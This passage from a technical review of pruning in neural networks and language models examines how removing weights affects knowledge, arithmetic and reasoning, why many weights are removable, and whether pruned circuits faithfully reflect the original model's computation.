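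Even the dense networks classified only about 40% of these images correctly. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, they judged that 44% of the affected ones required distinguishing between very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects or to have a wrong or inadequate label. Some of the changed answers are therefore not real mistakes. For example, a picture of a canoe and a paddle has two reasonable labels.

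### Facts and harder tasks

The LLM-KICK benchmark of 2023 tested whether pruned language models with good perplexity had nevertheless lost knowledge. According to the summary in *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), models pruned by every method did significantly worse on tasks that depend on knowledge, even at 25 to 30% sparsity, while perplexity hardly rose. Models pruned with regular patterns of zeros, the family that includes 2:4, lost more than 97% of their accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions.

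In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared questions that required a fact from the model's training with questions that supplied the necessary information in the prompt. Removing more than about 30% of the weights clearly reduced recall of facts, but models could lose 60 to 70% and still make good use of the prompt. Smaller dense models showed the same pattern. Because a small model has less room to store facts, the similarity suggests that pruned models lose some facts altogether, although it doesn't rule out that the facts are still stored and the model can't retrieve them.

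The *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) deleted the smallest weights from trained language models and measured the damage on tasks of varying difficulty. The deletions did more damage on harder tasks, and on difficult tasks further training did not fully repair it. Small weights can therefore look unnecessary on an easy test but still matter on a hard one. The incomplete recovery is some evidence that the loss is permanent, but it depends on how much training the researchers tried. At 99% sparsity, for example, BEST's perplexity halved with more and better training text.

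In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) proposed a direct test of whether compression erases knowledge or only makes it harder to retrieve. They trained a prompt, a short list of numbers placed before the input, without changing the compressed model's weights. If the prompt restored performance, the knowledge was presumably still in the model. For comparison, they used LoRA, which adds weights that could restore lost knowledge.

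Hoang and colleagues tried to repair a LLaMA-7B rounded to 3 bits per weight. Trained prompts raised its score on a trivia test from 33.0% to 36.4%, while LoRA reached at most 34.9%. They concluded that compression mostly displaces knowledge rather than erasing it. The evidence for pruning is much weaker. After SparseGPT had removed half the weights, their best repair raised average accuracy on nine tasks by only 0.37 percentage points. Comparing prompts with LoRA is also an imperfect test, because LoRA can redirect a model to knowledge it still has as well as teach it new knowledge. A success with LoRA would therefore not show that the knowledge had been lost.

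### Arithmetic at 70% sparsity

*Hidden in Plain Sight* also tested models pruned with BEST, its gradual method, on tasks that require them to write an answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights:

| Sparsity | Perplexity | Multiple choice | Factual questions | Grade-school arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.93 | 65.1% | 25.9% | 87.6% |
| 70% | 9.00 | 57.8% | 14.4% | 28.1% |
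| 90% | 13.49 | 44.8% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 16.08 | 41.6% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 23.39 | 39.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

At 70% sparsity, the model kept about three-quarters of its lead over random guessing on the multiple-choice tasks, a little over half of its score on factual questions, and less than a third of its score on arithmetic.

In one of the arithmetic problems, a worker earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime, so she earns $460 for 45 hours. The model with 70% sparsity correctly calculated $400 for the regular hours and an overtime rate of $12, but it then added the two to get $412 without multiplying the rate by the five overtime hours. At 95% sparsity, the model only repeated phrases from the question.

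A mistake in one step makes the whole answer wrong, which may be why pruned models get worse at arithmetic so quickly. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 97.4% of the time, it solves about 88% of the problems. At 77.5% per step, it solves only 28%. This calculation assumes that every problem has five steps and that errors are independent, but it shows how a moderate drop in reliability per step can look like the loss of a skill.

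The same effect may explain why the order here differs from the one that Jin, Clement and colleagues found. The prompt for a grade-school math problem contains all the numbers, so solving it requires no rare facts. But it does require several correct steps in a row, whereas a model can often look up an answer in its prompt in a single step.

These results don't establish how much of the loss comes from pruning. BEST also retrained the model on mostly general text, which may have weakened its arithmetic even without pruning. The paper doesn't include a dense Qwen3-8B retrained on the same text, which would have shown whether it did. The paper suggests trying to restore the lost abilities with targeted training. If this brought arithmetic back much faster than it could teach an equally sparse model that had never learned it, part of the skill must have survived.

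### A collapse at only 20%?

A far more alarming result comes from Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. They pruned the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B with Wanda and asked it to reason step by step before answering. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, and StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that combine several facts:

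| Sparsity | Perplexity | Arithmetic | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.23 | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 8.37 | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% |
| 20% | 8.70 | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% |
| 50% | 55.6 | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% |

The score on science questions nearly halved with a fifth of the weights removed, but something other than lost ability must be affecting the scores. More pruning should not repair a model, yet some scores rose with it. Arithmetic fell by 20 points at 10% sparsity and then recovered most of the loss at 20%. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the ARC-Challenge score fell from 55.2% to 34.0% at 10% sparsity but rose to 44.7% at 50%.

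The scoring is a likely cause. Sheth and colleagues counted an answer only if the model's last line was exactly "Answer:" followed by a letter. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, but the Llama model scored 8.5% at 50% sparsity. It must often have failed to produce a valid last line, whether or not it had worked out the right answer.

The perplexities are suspicious too. Wagner and colleagues measured 9.14 after Wanda removed half the weights of the ordinary Llama 3 8B, while Sheth and colleagues report 55.6 for the instruction-trained version. Sheth and colleagues calibrated on reasoning problems instead of web text, which may explain part of the difference, but a jump from 6.23 to 8.37 at only 10% sparsity is very large for Wanda. The number of test questions is also unclear. The paper mentions 128 examples per task, but this seems to be the size of the calibration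 sample, since no number of correct answers out of 128 would give 79.5% or 81.1%.

The drop to 43.9% is therefore poor evidence that a model loses its scientific knowledge at 20% sparsity. Reading the unscored answers would help show whether it does, as would comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters. If the right letter still ranked highest, pruning would mainly have disrupted how the model presents its answer.

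### Reasoning that does not end

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, drew a similar distinction for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought, end it with a special marker and then give a final answer. They used SparseGPT to prune several such models, including two based on Qwen with 7 and 14 billion weights. Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens per problem, and its answer counted as wrong if it had not ended its reasoning by then.

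To look for lost abilities, they took problems that the dense model had solved and checked what happened to them after pruning. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight model on 262 difficult problems from a mathematics test called MATH-500:

| Sparsity | Still correct | Did not finish | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

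Almost all the additional failures at 60% sparsity came from chains of thought that did not end. Pruning may not have caused the wrong answers, because these models choose their tokens partly at random and can get a problem wrong on a second attempt after solving it once. The model already gave wrong answers to about 5% of the problems at only 10% sparsity.

When the model finished, it was right 95.3% of the time at 50% sparsity and 93.5% at 60%. It may have finished the easier problems and got stuck on the harder ones, so these figures don't show that its ability was intact on all the problems.

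On two other tests, pruning to 60% sparsity harmed more than the same model's ability to finish its answers. On AIME-25, a set of 30 competition problems, unfinished attempts rose from 18% to 28% between 50% and 60% sparsity, and wrong answers also rose from 18% to 28%. On programming problems, its accuracy among finished attempts fell from 73% to 48%.

### More time and the replay test

Giving pruned models more time to finish did not improve their results much. Nguyen and colleagues let the unfinished attempts on AIME-25 continue to 65,536 tokens. At 50% sparsity, 36 of the 51 unfinished attempts by the 7-billion-weight model ended, but only two of those were correct. At 60% sparsity, 10 of 68 ended and none were correct.

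Pruning might instead have damaged the model's ability to recognise when to stop. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues fed the dense model's correct solutions to the pruned model token by token. They recorded the probability that the pruned model assigned to the end marker at the point where the dense model had ended its reasoning.

On MATH-500, this probability was 99.6% at 50% sparsity and 92.4% at 60%. The 60% model could therefore still recognise the end of a good solution, even though it often failed to reach one in its own output. At 70% sparsity, the probability fell to 4%, which was still far higher than at earlier points in the solution but usually too low to make the model stop.

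A replay makes it easier to stop correctly, because the dense model has already written the solution, including its last sentence. That sentence may sound like a conclusion, so the pruned model could recognise it without checking the mathematics. The test shows that the pruned model can still stop after suitable text, but not that it can detect whether its own solution is complete.

### Going round in circles

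Nguyen and colleagues then looked at what the models write instead of stopping. They gave each model a dense model's solution, cut off just after the correct answer appeared, and let it continue. They called a paragraph repetitive if its eight-word sequences overlapped heavily with those of an earlier paragraph.

Pruned models start repeating themselves more often and are less likely to stop. On MATH-500, the dense 7-billion-weight model followed a new paragraph with a repetitive one 2.5% of the time, and this rose to 8.6% at 60% sparsity. The chance that a repetitive paragraph was followed by another rose from 15.7% to 32.5%. Most repetitive paragraphs were still followed by a new one, although this measure doesn't detect repetition in different words.

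A second replay test supported the same conclusion. At places where the dense model had written a word such as "wait" or "hmm", Nguyen and colleagues compared two possible next paragraphs, one repeating the previous paragraph and the other giving the dense model's own next step. The pruned models still preferred the new step on average, but the preference weakened steadily as sparsity rose. It also weakened at ordinary paragraph breaks, so the pull towards repetition is general and not specific to places where the model wrote such words.

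### Correct answers in unfinished solutions

Many of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues searched them for the correct value after phrases such as "thus the answer" or "so we get". At 60% sparsity, they found it in 41.4% of the 7-billion-weight model's unfinished MATH-500 attempts, typically after about 2,100 tokens. An AI judge agreed with this search on 96% of 250 sampled attempts.

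A model that states the correct answer in an unfinished attempt might not have settled on it, because a long chain of thought can propose several values and reject the right one. A better test is to cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer. When Nguyen and colleagues did this after 8,192 tokens, the 60% model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 70.2% to 75.0%. This is close to the 75.2% they calculated by counting every unfinished attempt that already stated the correct answer as correct.

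The dense model scored 85.1%, so stopping in time would recover about a third of the accuracy that the 7-billion-weight model lost at 60% sparsity. In the 14-billion-weight model, it would recover only about an eighth of the loss. Most of the unfinished attempts did not contain the correct answer, so the failure to stop explains less of the damage than one would infer from the table of solved problems. On AIME-25, forcing an answer did not help the 7-billion-weight model at all.

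Nguyen and colleagues also tried to repair the stopping itself. They compared the model's internal values in continuations that ended with those in continuations that didn't, and took the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's internal values at every token made it more likely to finish, with no change to its weights. These are the accuracies of the 7-billion-weight model on MATH-500:

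| Sparsity | Unmodified | With the added difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 73.7% |
| 70% | 21.9% | 39.7% |

The gain at 70% sparsity is the clearest evidence that some of the lost accuracy comes from an ability that pruning disrupted but did not remove. Nguyen and colleagues derived the intervention from other problems, so it contains no mathematics specific to the test, yet it nearly doubled the score. At 60% sparsity, it corrected between 26% and 44% of the unfinished attempts, depending on the model, while trying again corrected 17%. But it did no better than a second try on attempts that had finished with a wrong answer.

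Even so, the repaired model at 70% sparsity scored less than half as well as the dense one. On programming problems, training the surviving weights helped more than the intervention did. Training raised the accuracy of the model at 60% sparsity from 14.7% to 33.4%, while the intervention raised it to 19.5%. The dense model scored 59.2%. Nguyen and colleagues take these results as a sign that heavy pruning destroys some abilities outright. But the training used correct solutions by the larger 14-billion-weight model, so part of the improvement may be new learning.

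### Calibrating on reasoning

SparseGPT and Wanda choose which weights to delete based partly on the inputs those weights receive on calibration data, which is usually ordinary web text. Suppose a weight of 1.0 has a typical input of 0.1 on web text but 3 when the model is working through a problem, and a weight of 0.5 has an input of 1 in both cases. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by its typical input, so on web text it scores the weights 0.1 and 0.5 and deletes the first. If the calibration data consists of worked problems, the scores are 3 and 0.5, and Wanda deletes the second. Deleting the first weight might therefore barely change perplexity on web text but still damage the model's reasoning.

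Two recent methods therefore calibrate on reasoning. Reasoning-Aware Compression (RAC) records the inputs to each layer while the dense model reads the problems and while it writes its own solutions. OBC collects correct and incorrect solutions and gives more weight to the tokens in steps that influenced the outcome.

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on OBC, used both methods with SparseGPT to remove half the weights of the 7-billion-weight model. On programming problems, the model scored 42.1% with OBC and 32.6% with RAC, and it finished 64% of its attempts with OBC and 37% with RAC. Both versions had the same number of weights and were pruned with the same algorithm, so the difference comes from the calibration. The model scored 31.8% with Wanda and web text, but that comparison changes both the pruning method and the data.

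Sheth and colleagues saw a similar effect with their own method, which protects the attention components whose removal most increases error on calibration problems. When they calibrated it on Wikipedia text instead of reasoning problems, perplexity stayed about the same, but the model tended to do worse on arithmetic and science questions, particularly at 20% sparsity. They give no figures for this comparison, and the doubts about their scoring also apply here.

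## Why can so many weights be removed?

A reasoning model with half its weights removed still solved more than nine in ten of the difficult problems it had solved before. A weight might be removable for three reasons: its effect may be negligible, its work may overlap with that of other weights that can take over if adjusted, or the network may already contain a full duplicate of it, so that nothing needs adjusting. We can't tell from a sparsity figure which reason applies, but some experiments can help separate them.

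### Negligible, overlapping or duplicated

A weight has a negligible effect if it is small, if its input is small, or if the result barely changes the output of later layers. A weight whose effect overlaps with that of other weights can also be removed, but the others must be adjusted to compensate. In the three-weight example from Optimal Brain Surgeon, deleting the first weight does little harm only if the second is increased.

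When one unit fully duplicates another, either can be removed without adjusting the remaining weights. Suppose two units detect the same pattern and each sends 1.5 to a later unit, which outputs 1 whenever it receives at least 1. The later unit outputs 1 whether it receives 3 from both units or 1.5 from one, so removing either one doesn't change the output, even if its weights are large.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

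| Reason | Random deletion | Deletion with a weight update | Deletion of large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible effect | Harmful, because it also hits weights that matter | The update helps little | Very harmful |
| Overlap | Harmful | The update repairs much of the damage | Harmful at first, but repairable |
| Full duplicate | Harmless while a copy remains | No update needed | Harmless while a copy remains |

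Random deletion can miss duplicated parts of a network because it often breaks both copies. If two copies each depend on ten weights, deleting 10% of the weights at random breaks a given copy about 65% of the time and both copies 42% of the time. Random deletion quickly ruined the 1989 digit recogniser, which suggests that most of its weights had no duplicate, but the test could have missed larger duplicated parts.

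Magnitude pruning and Wanda can identify only negligible weights. SparseGPT can also exploit overlap because, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out, it is the only one of the three that accounts for correlations between inputs. None of them can find a duplicate that shows up only in a later layer.

### What a bell curve predicts

Suppose an output is the sum of many weights multiplied by their inputs. The inputs are equally large on average and uncorrelated, so the product of any two different inputs averages to zero. The average squared output is then proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and deleting some of them costs

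$$
\text{share of squared output lost} = \frac{\sum_{\text{deleted}} w^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} w^2}
$$

Squaring makes small weights count for very little. A weight one-tenth as large as another contributes only one-hundredth as much.

Many weights in neural networks roughly follow a bell curve, as Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, note. Take a bell curve centred on zero and measure the weights in standard deviations. If we delete every weight between $-t$ and $t$, which is a fraction $p$ of them all, the share lost is

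$$
\int_{-t}^{t} w^2\,\phi(w)\,dw = p - 2t\,\phi(t)
$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the curve. Half the weights lie within 0.674 of zero, where the height is 0.318, so the smallest half carry 0.5 − 2 × 0.674 × 0.318, or about 7% of the squared output. Deleting half the weights at random would cost 50%. Kuzmin and colleagues use the same integral, and their figure for 75% sparsity (a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.6 decibels) corresponds to a loss of about 28%.

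A 7% loss in squared output means the typical error is about 27% as large as the typical output, which is small but not trivial. The error can be this small even if the layer has no duplicates, overlap or excess capacity. At 90% sparsity, however, the deleted weights account for 56% of the squared output, so networks that still work at that sparsity need another explanation.

### A real layer

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALPS*, measured the actual loss in one attention layer of OPT-13B, with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs. They deleted its smallest weights, then computed the best possible correction of the others. The table compares their results with the calculation for a bell curve and for a Laplace distribution, which has more weights close to zero and more very large ones. Each figure is the share of the squared output lost:

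| Weights deleted | Random | Smallest, bell curve | Smallest, Laplace | Smallest, real layer | Real layer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7% | 3% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 13% | 7% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 22% | 12% | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 35% | 22% | 19.8% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 56% | 40% | 36.6% | 17.8% |

Up to 70% sparsity, the real layer loses half as much as the bell curve predicts, or slightly less. Its losses are close to the Laplace distribution's at every sparsity. This similarity doesn't prove that its weights follow a Laplace distribution, because unequal or correlated inputs could have a similar effect.

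The last column shows the overlap. If the inputs were uncorrelated, no correction could help, but here the correction removes about two-thirds of the error at 50% sparsity and half of it at 90%. The error at 50% was already small without the correction, but at 90% the correction lowers the error by almost a fifth of the squared output.

A better mask helps too. Meng and colleagues also developed a method that searches for a good mask for the whole layer, and with the best correction it reduced the loss at 90% sparsity to 11.3%. Wanda's mask gave 18.7% with the same kind of correction, slightly worse than deleting the smallest weights. A score designed to find negligible weights is therefore not the best way to choose which weights to remove when the remaining ones can be adjusted.

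When inputs are correlated, pruning can add less error even if the surviving weights keep their values, because the errors from two deletions may cancel. *SparseSwaps* (Zimmer, Roux and colleagues, 2025) improves an existing mask by exchanging kept weights for pruned ones, one pair at a time. This reduced the error within a layer by up to 60% compared with Wanda.

### Where the calculation breaks down

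Inputs often differ greatly in size, most obviously in layers with outlier features. Suppose half the inputs are three times as large as the others, but their weights are typically one-third as large, so both halves contribute equally to the output. Deleting the smallest half of the weights then removes 72% of those on the large inputs, and the squared error is 12.5% of the squared output instead of 7%. Using Wanda's ranking reduces the error to 7% again.

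The error in one layer is also a poor predictor of the damage to a whole model. With magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity, the layer discussed above lost only 3.2% of its squared output, but pruning every layer this way ruined OPT-13B. Other layers may have lost much more, and Wagner and colleagues found that errors can grow as they pass through a model.

Even so, the calculation fits the broad pattern in language models, where one-shot methods work well at about 50% sparsity and fail at 90%. The models that still worked at 90% had all been trained further. This training can exploit overlap across the whole network, but it can also change the remaining weights so that they perform the task in a new way.

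### Do wider networks have more weights to spare?

If a network used only as many weights as its task required, a wider network trained on the same task should have more weights that can be removed. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024) by training small image classifiers at different widths. They then repeatedly deleted the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5%.

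The table gives the share of weights left at that point. The expected figures assume that every network needs the same number of weights as the one of standard width, or all of its weights if it has fewer:

| Width | Fully connected, expected | Fully connected, measured | Residual, expected | Residual, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 100% | 70.6% | 100% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 times | 91.0% | 50.7% | 98.6% | 53.1% |
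| Standard | 43.3% | 43.3% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| 2 times | 19.5% | 39.0% | 26.4% | 54.4% |
| 5 times | 6.0% | 32.2% | not tested | not tested |

Schoots and colleagues conclude that the share of weights that can be pruned is largely independent of width. This fits the residual networks, small relatives of ResNet50, well, but their widths differed only by a factor of 20. In the fully connected networks, which covered the full 50-fold range, the share of weights left after pruning fell by more than half.

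The number of weights left still grew from about 17,000 in the narrowest fully connected network to 622,000 in the widest. The wide networks did not need so many, because the narrow ones trained to the same error. Training seems to spread a task over many more weights than the task requires.

In a bell curve, the smallest half of the weights contribute about 7% of the squared output whether a layer has a thousand weights or a million, which could explain why the prunable share changes so little. The fall in the fully connected networks suggests that wide ones also have some extra redundancy, which would fit with larger language models tending to be easier to prune.

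Small values before training cannot explain why so many weights can be removed from the wider fully connected networks. In the two main layers of those networks, weights that started small were less likely than chance to finish small. Weights that started small did tend to stay small in the first layers of convolutional networks trained with Adam. Schoots and colleagues also considered whether wide networks learn different functions or more specialised units, but their evidence was inconclusive.

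Magnitude pruning measures how many weights a network needs in its current form, not the size of the smallest network that could do the task. It may also overestimate that number, because it doesn't always remove the weights that matter least.

### Frivolous units

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) studied whole units instead of single weights. They call a unit prunable if removing it leaves the network's output almost unchanged, and redundant if a weighted sum of other units' activities can reproduce its activity. Many units are both, but a unit can be one without the other.

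For example, suppose a unit feeds the output through a weight of 1. If we replace it with two exact copies whose weights are 10.5 and −9.5, the output stays the same because the weights add up to 1. Deleting the second copy would multiply the contribution by 10.5, and deleting the first would multiply it by −9.5. Either copy is redundant, but we can delete it without changing the output only if we also change the other's weight to 1.

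An exact copy of a unit therefore does not always fully duplicate its job. In this example the jobs only overlap, because removing the copy requires a correction. Conversely, a unit may respond to something that no other unit detects, yet be prunable because the next layer gives it a weight of zero.

Casper and colleagues tested which kind appears in practice by training networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. They switched off random units and counted how many test images kept the same label. They measured redundancy separately, by how closely the units' activities were related.

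The results depended partly on the size of the starting weights. When versions of AlexNet started with small random weights, wider networks withstood the loss of random units better. With larger starting weights, width helped much less, but the units in wide networks became more correlated. Greater width did not reduce accuracy in either case, so two networks can be equally accurate and have different kinds of spare capacity.

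In ResNet18 and Inception-v3, two larger image classifiers, the ability to withstand random removals grew much faster than network size, while redundancy grew roughly in proportion to it. Random removal alone can't show why a unit is prunable, because performance would hold up whether the unit does nothing or has a working backup.

### A random fifth of a layer

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied the last layer before the output of a ResNet50 trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They picked 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons at random and trained a new linear classifier on those neurons alone. On CIFAR-10, a simpler test with ten categories, it came within 5% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the whole layer.

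Different random selections of neurons gave very similar results, so the useful information was spread throughout the layer. Nanda and colleagues explain this by comparing the neurons with principal components, the combinations of neurons that capture the most variation in a layer's activity. When $k$ was large enough, $k$ random neurons worked about as well as the $k$ best components. The neurons' activities overlap so much that a moderately large random sample captures most of the variation.

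How many neurons seemed redundant depended heavily on the task. The researchers could discard 90% of the neurons and keep 90% of the full layer's performance on CIFAR-10 or on a test with 37 breeds of pet. To keep the same share of performance, they could discard only half on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and only 20% on a test with 102 kinds of flower. They suggest that tasks with more categories need more neurons. Using fewer neurons could also widen the differences in accuracy between categories, so a good average may again not show losses in some of them.

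This experiment trained a new classifier for each selection of neurons, so it is evidence for overlap between neurons, not for full duplicates. It doesn't show that the original network could still recognise 1,000 categories after losing four-fifths of the layer with no other changes.

### Compressibility and complexity

Overlap also affects the shape of the error surface. Suppose two weights always receive the same input and should add up to 2, so the error is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$. The error is zero everywhere on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, which includes the settings (1, 1) and (2, 0). Moving along this line from (1, 1) to (2, 0) prunes the second weight without increasing the error.

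Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures flat regions like this with the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose error is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$. At the bottom of an ordinary bowl with $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. The example has two weights, but its $\lambda$ is only 1/2, the same as for a bowl with one weight.

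A lower coefficient leaves more room for imprecise weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimate the number of bits needed per weight as

$$
b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}
$$

For an error tolerance of about one in a million, the formula gives 10 bits per weight for a two-weight bowl and 5 for the example. The bowl's curvature affects only smaller terms, which the formula omits. In this theory, the limit on compression therefore depends mainly on how many directions are flat and how flat they are, rather than on how steep the others are.

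Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different stages of training. They rounded the weights ever more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated coefficient ($R^2$ = 0.98). Models became harder to compress as training went on, which agrees with the finding that pruning damages heavily trained models more.

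The coefficient and the amount of training rose together, however, so a close correlation between the coefficient and compressibility doesn't show that one causes the other. Estimates of the coefficient are also uncertain in large models. Most of the evidence concerns rounding weights, not pruning them. Urdshals and colleagues tried removing random attention heads (groups of weights that work together within an attention layer) and retraining briefly, but the resulting curves were too irregular to compare with the coefficient. The theory plausibly explains why networks are compressible, but nobody has yet shown that the coefficient predicts how many individual weights a network can lose.

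### Single weights that a model cannot lose

A few weights are so important that removing even one can wreck a language model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified such weights, and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models. Zeroing a single weight in Mistral 7B made its perplexity too large to measure, and zeroing two in OLMo-7B raised it from 9.59 to 42,024. Zeroing two of the largest weights in each of five other models had almost no effect, so size alone is not enough to identify these weights. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) ranked weights by their value times their gradient and found that removing about 1,500 of them, or one in two million, reduced Llama 3.2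 3B's scores on most tests to nearly zero.

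## Does the surviving network show how the original one computes?

A language model can lose billions of its weights and still work, but losing certain others breaks it. If the surviving weights do all the computing and the deleted ones did nothing, we could learn how a network computes by pruning it and studying what is left. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered a version of this idea, in which the unnecessary weights only obscure a simpler function.

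Many deleted weights contributed to the original network's computation, because pruning can remove a weight if others can compensate for it. Whether the remaining weights still do what they did before depends on how the pruning method chooses them and on what happens to them afterwards.

### Retraining can build something new

In the three-weight example, Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the first weight and raises the second from 1.1 to 2.0. Someone who saw only the pruned network would conclude that one connection carried the whole signal, although the original network split it almost equally between two.

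Gradient retraining can change far more than this. At 99% sparsity, Llama 2 7B predicts text tolerably only after training changes the surviving weights. That training optimizes only next-token prediction, so the new weights need not carry out the original computation.

Retraining also changes a network that has lost no weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned and retrained the image classifier DeiT-III, and gave a dense copy the same retraining as a control. One test measured how well the most important neurons in the last block separated one category of image from the rest, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The original network scored 0.853, the retrained dense copy 0.773, and the network with 70% sparsity 0.791. Retraining alone lowered the score more than pruning and retraining together, but without the control, the neurons' lower selectivity would have seemed to be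 an effect of pruning.

### A mask can create a function

Leaving every weight at its trained value and looking only for a good mask would avoid this problem. But a mask alone can improve a network's performance, even without training. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) applied masks to networks with random, untrained weights. With a well-chosen mask, such a network classified handwritten digits far better than the 10% expected by chance.

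Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took this much further. They fixed the random weights and gave each one a score $s$. The network used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, and training changed the scores instead of the weights. For the weight $w_{ij}$ from unit $j$ to unit $i$, the rule is

$$
s_{ij} \leftarrow s_{ij} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i}\,w_{ij}\,x_j
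$$

Here $a_i$ is the total input to unit $i$, $x_j$ is the output of unit $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose the slope $\partial E/\partial a_i$ is −2, so a larger input would reduce the error. The score then rises for a weight that contributes +0.5 to that input and falls for one that contributes −0.5. The rule also updates the scores of weights that are switched off, so they can return to the network.

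These are the results on ImageNet:

| Network | Non-zero weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained normally | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained normally | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights from a bell curve, with a mask | 20.6 million | 67.95% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random signs only, with a mask | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

In the last version, all the weights in a layer had the same absolute value and differed only in sign, so magnitude pruning could not have ranked them. Everything the network had learned was in the mask. A mask can hold a lot of information, since specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits.

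A mask can produce a chosen function from random weights. Suppose an output should be 0.5 times an input, and an untrained network connects the two by four paths with strengths of 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.7. Keeping only the first two paths gives exactly 0.5. Four paths allow 16 masks, and 20 paths allow about a million, so some mask in a wide network will closely match almost any target. Consistent with this, Ramanujan and colleagues found that masks worked better in wider networks, even when the number of weights kept stayed the same.

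The result extends beyond image classifiers. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) reports that masked networks of random weights, using pre-trained tables to turn words into numbers, reached 98% and 92% of the performance of larger, trained Transformers on two translation tests.

Finding a successful mask therefore doesn't prove that the function was there beforehand. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, showed this in a small trained language model. The ordinary task was to continue a phrase such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. Drori then invented a nonsense version, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet a search for the parts responsible found about 30 nodes (single neurons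 or channels) that followed it with more than 95% accuracy with everything else switched off.

The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, fewer than the nonsense task. Comparing mask sizes in this way could serve as a control. If the mask for a real task is no smaller than the mask for a nonsense task of the same form, its success is weak evidence about how the original model computes.

### Different masks can work equally well

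If two very different masks preserve a network's performance, we can't conclude that either one is the mechanism. In the three-weight row, deleting the first weight or the second adds almost the same error once the other is adjusted to compensate, so a trivial difference determines which of them survives.

Large networks pruned with different masks perform similarly after retraining or adjustment. For example, after Wagner and colleagues adjusted the surviving weights of Qwen2.5 72B, its perplexity was almost the same with a magnitude mask as with a Wanda mask.

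Two masks that perform equally well may overlap a lot or a little. Any measured overlap has to be compared with chance, which depends on the sparsity. Two random masks share, on average, half of the weights they keep at 50% sparsity and a tenth at 90%. An overlap of 60% is therefore only slightly above chance at 50% sparsity, but six times chance at 90%.

Drori tested whether masks that look equally good produce the same behaviour on new examples. The task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the last word must match the gender of the first name. The examples used to find the masks always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by predicting the opposite gender to the second.

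Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target error. Drori then tested sentences with two names of the same gender, where only the first strategy works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in these sentences, so it must mostly have used the first of the two names. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero. These circuits had performed well on the original examples by a method that the model was not using.

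### Prunability depends on the coordinates

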